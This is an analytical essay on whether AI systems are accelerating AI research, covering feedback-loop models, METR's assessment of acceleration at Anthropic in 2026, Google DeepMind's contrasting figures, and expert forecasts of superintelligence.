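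"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (Silver and Sutton, 2025) predicted that data from AI systems' own experience would eventually far exceed human data. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 support this prediction in areas where a program can check the result. However, the systems that made those discoveries still started from human text, which suggests that experience adds to pre-training rather than replacing it. Continual learning over months remains mostly untested, because most models' weights stay fixed after release.

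Real-world experience is also slow to collect. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), Arvind Narayanan argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop, because self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to meet real failures before they can learn from them. If an agent ruins one booking in 10,000 and its developer needs 100 such failures to correct the problem, customers have to make a million bookings first. More chips would not shorten that wait unless a simulation reproduced the same failures. If he is right, progress should be fast in mathematics and programming and slower where mistakes have serious consequences, which is broadly the pattern so far.

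### LeCun on world models

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks that language models lack a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of actions. He argues that text contains too little information to build one. He estimates that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model. The comparison is rough, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical and a byte of text usually carries more meaning than a byte of vision.

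LeCun also argued that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has an independent chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability:

(1 − e)ⁿ

With a per-token error rate of e = 1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts. Yet reasoning models solve problems using answers many times that length. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to check its steps and try alternatives.

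A more specific prediction also failed. In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. OpenAI's chatbots answered such questions correctly within about a year.

These failures weaken the claim that a model cannot learn about the physical world from text, but answering a question about a table is much easier than clearing one. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which follows LeCun's approach, could guide robot arms only in simple tasks. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that develops world models. If he is right, language models will keep falling short in robotics even as they advance in mathematics, so the 2026 results in mathematics and programming do not test his view.

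## Whether AI research done by AI speeds up the trend

Limits on chips, money and data could slow AI progress, but AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up. If better models make researchers more productive, the next models arrive sooner and raise productivity again. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term broadly, including for cases where people still do almost all of the work or where the gains quickly fade.

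Extending a straight line through past results assumes a constant rate of progress. When AI does AI research, the rate depends on how good the models already are, so a line fitted to earlier data will underestimate later progress if this feedback is strong.

### A model of the feedback loop

Research needs labour, from people or AI systems, and compute for experiments. Two METR researchers and seven other economists worked through a series of models of this process in July 2026, according to METR (2026). A very simple model gives labour and compute equal weight:

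research per month = √(L × C)

L is labour and C is compute for experiments. Doubling both doubles the amount of research, while doubling only labour multiplies it by √2, or about 1.41.

If AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of its software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. L doubles while C stays the same, so research goes √2 (about 1.41) times faster. But improvements get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes d times as much research as the one before, and therefore d / √2 times as long. Progress accelerates if d is below 1.41 and slows down if d is above it. The table uses made-up values of d and assumes the first doubling takes six months.

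| | d = 1.2 | d = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.1 months | 12.5 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.4 months | 31 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 2.7 years | 13 years |

At a constant pace, ten doublings would take five years. AI does all the research in both columns, so full automation does not guarantee acceleration.

The formula also assumes that extra labour always helps. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a debate over whether labour and compute are instead complements, meaning that a shortage of one limits the value of the other. For example, the amount of research might be 2 / (1/L + 1/C). With C fixed at 1, raising L from 1 to 10 increases research 1.8-fold, and no amount of labour can more than double it. With the square-root formula, 10 times the labour gives 3.2 times as much research,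 and 1,000 times gives 32 times as much.

Forethought examines two practical forms of this limit. A fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments in parallel, and training each new generation of models may take months, regardless of how many AI researchers there are. But Forethought notes that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could get faster. In the model above, if each doubling of efficiency also halved the compute an experiment needs, C would in effect double along with L. Progress would then accelerate for any d below 2, including 1.7, the value at which it fizzled out earlier.

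### Faster workers, faster companies and automated research

Claims that AI speeds up research can refer to how much faster individual workers do their jobs, how fast a company's models improve, or how much of the research AI does without people. These three measures can differ greatly within the same company.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict definition of a fourfold speed-up, under which a company would be equally happy with its current AI tools or with no AI and staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. If AI makes 80% of a job ten times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes only 1 / (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6 times faster. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

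A company's progress speeds up by less than its workers do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how large a worker's speed-up would have to be for overall progress to double:

- If training compute and algorithmic efficiency normally contribute equally to progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
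- Efficiency research needs both labour and compute for experiments. With the square-root formula, labour has to speed up by the square of that range, or about four to nine times.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the required speed-up grows over time. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is tenfold.

The Indian Express reported that in informal polls in October, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not produce an equal gain for the company. The polls therefore add little support to Cotra's similar,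 tenfold estimate.

Other measures of how much AI speeds up workers are also unreliable. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a survey of AI users by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew that people had overestimated such gains before.

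Randomised trials, which assign tasks to be done with or without AI, should be more reliable. METR (2026) reports that in its trials, the tools of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down, while newer ones sped them up. But programmers have become so reluctant to work without AI that the method no longer works well. One told METR that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is.

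Fully automated research is further off. METR learned during its study of Anthropic that AI speeds up research there mainly by assisting people. Anthropic reports that Claude, under human supervision, did about a quarter of the company's research from start to finish in August 2026, up from almost none earlier in the year.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

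The main result in the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic's internal index, AECI, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, according to the LessWrong user dprkay in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), so the earlier trend was about 15 points a year.

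METR's overall estimate is about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, based partly on evidence it could not publish. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the causes multiply, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2⁰·⁸, or 1.7. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. The acceleration also began around the time Claude became able to program on its own for hours.

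Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

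The result matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which set a threshold at two years of progress in one year. In August, the company reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Rodriguez, the factor was 1.97 in the company's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the two-year threshold.

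### Other explanations for the steeper curve

METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the index. The estimate also depends partly on models that outsiders cannot test, including three that finished training between July and October 2026. An earlier analysis without the newest models gave a speed-up of about 1.7.

Toby Ord argues that part of the increase was a one-time jump. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and allowing for a jump reduces the lasting speed-up to a factor of about 1.4. Growth at 1.4 times the earlier rate of 15 points a year would account for roughly 21 of the 29 points gained in a year, and the jump would account for the other eight. The LessWrong user dprkay also found that a jump combined with a lasting speed-up of 1.63 fits the data quite well. This is compatible with METR's finding about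 compute, because a company can put an unusually large share of its training compute into one model while its total grows steadily.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the index was the part of METR's reasoning that it could publish, not its main reason for its conclusion. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

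Anthropic may also have been late to benefit from reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the best public models did not end up improving four times as fast as the original trend. Large-scale reinforcement learning could then explain both changes without any help from AI doing research. This is a serious alternative explanation for the start of Anthropic's acceleration, but it is harder to assess for the current pace, because METR's reasons for attributing that pace to AI are redacted.

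### Google DeepMind and the public record

By contrast, Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found no significant overall speed-up of AI research from AI, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI wrote over 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to contribute to about 88% of code changes. The share of changes handed over entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. The assessment relied on a survey of only 12 senior managers and specialists.

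After April 1, 2026, an internal index based on 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month, 1.3 times the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. The company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and compute rather than to AI doing research.

Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that by late November, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's gains to recursive self-improvement, and AI agents controlled part of the compute used to develop new models. Google DeepMind's claim included no measured speed-up, so it does not overturn the October figures, though agents may have become more useful since then.

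| Measure | Speed-up | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9× | After October 2025 with before |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4× | After October 2025 with before |
| Google DeepMind's internal index | 1.3×, not significant | After April 2026 with before |
| Best public ECI score | No clear second increase | Roughly straight line since reasoning models arrived in 2024 |

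These results conflict less than they appear to. DeepMind's 1.3 equals the bottom of METR's range and comes from about half a year of recent data, which is too little to distinguish a moderate speed-up from none. If its progress had already sped up in late 2025, the comparison period would include some of the gain. A single company can also speed up without changing the public record, either by catching up with its rivals or by keeping its best models private. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been unusually low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

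The causes are still disputed. DeepMind credited compute and investment for Argon's strong result, while METR ruled out faster compute growth at Anthropic. Both can be right, because the companies may use AI differently. METR's finding for Anthropic cannot be applied to the whole industry.

Both companies' indices also rely on tests that are easy to score. Naam's figures for real research tasks at OpenAI show much less progress at an 80% success rate, so progress may have sped up more on well-specified tasks than on others. Such indices could also understate progress. METR notes that progress on mathematics tests has not sped up much, although AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

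### Forecasts after the report

The most extreme forecasts assume that the speed-up compounds. Rodriguez gives the example of two years' progress taking one year, then six months, three months and six weeks. The first step has already happened. If the time kept halving, all the remaining steps together would take at most one more year. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But we can't tell from one year at double speed whether the next step will be shorter. If d is high, AI must speed up researchers more and more just to keep the current pace.

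| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Buck Shlegeris | About a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Superintelligence in 2027; over 50% for AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcast host | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | About 20% for AI better than any human expert before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation |

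In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains the change from an earlier forecast of most of a decade. Kokotajlo and Erdil gave their forecasts in a conversation, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They agreed that the difference between 20% and 50% is not huge.

Some forecasts already gave short timelines before METR's study. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60% (Clark 2026, *Import AI 455*). Earlier that year, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of full automation by the same date at just under 30%. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, said METR's report greatly raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within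 one to two years.

### What the next year's data could decide

If METR or Anthropic publishes AECI scores through October 2027, they will separate several of these explanations. Starting from the current trend of about 29 points a year, the gain over the next 12 months would be roughly:

| Explanation | Gain in AECI by October 2027 |
|---|---|
| Only a one-time jump, then a return to the earlier rate | 15 points |
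| Ord's lasting speed-up of 1.4 | 21 points |
| A constant speed-up of 1.9 | 29 points |
| A rate that doubles again over the year | 42 points |

These differences are larger than the uncertainty in a typical recent ECI score, which is about three points in either direction. But another unusually large training run could again look like acceleration, so the scores need to come from several models.

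A gain of 29 points would fit either a steady contribution from AI or a late benefit from reasoning models. Results from other companies could help distinguish the two. OpenAI has used large-scale reinforcement learning since 2024, so a second acceleration there would be hard to attribute to a delayed benefit from that method. Another half-year of data for Google DeepMind's index would also show whether its 1.3-fold increase was noise.

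Direct evidence about the cause would be more useful still. McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace. It would help to know which research tasks AI completes alone and how much time and compute they take, especially if the figures included failures and work that no program can score. If AI did far more of that work while the index kept rising at the same rate, experiments or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would probably be limiting progress.
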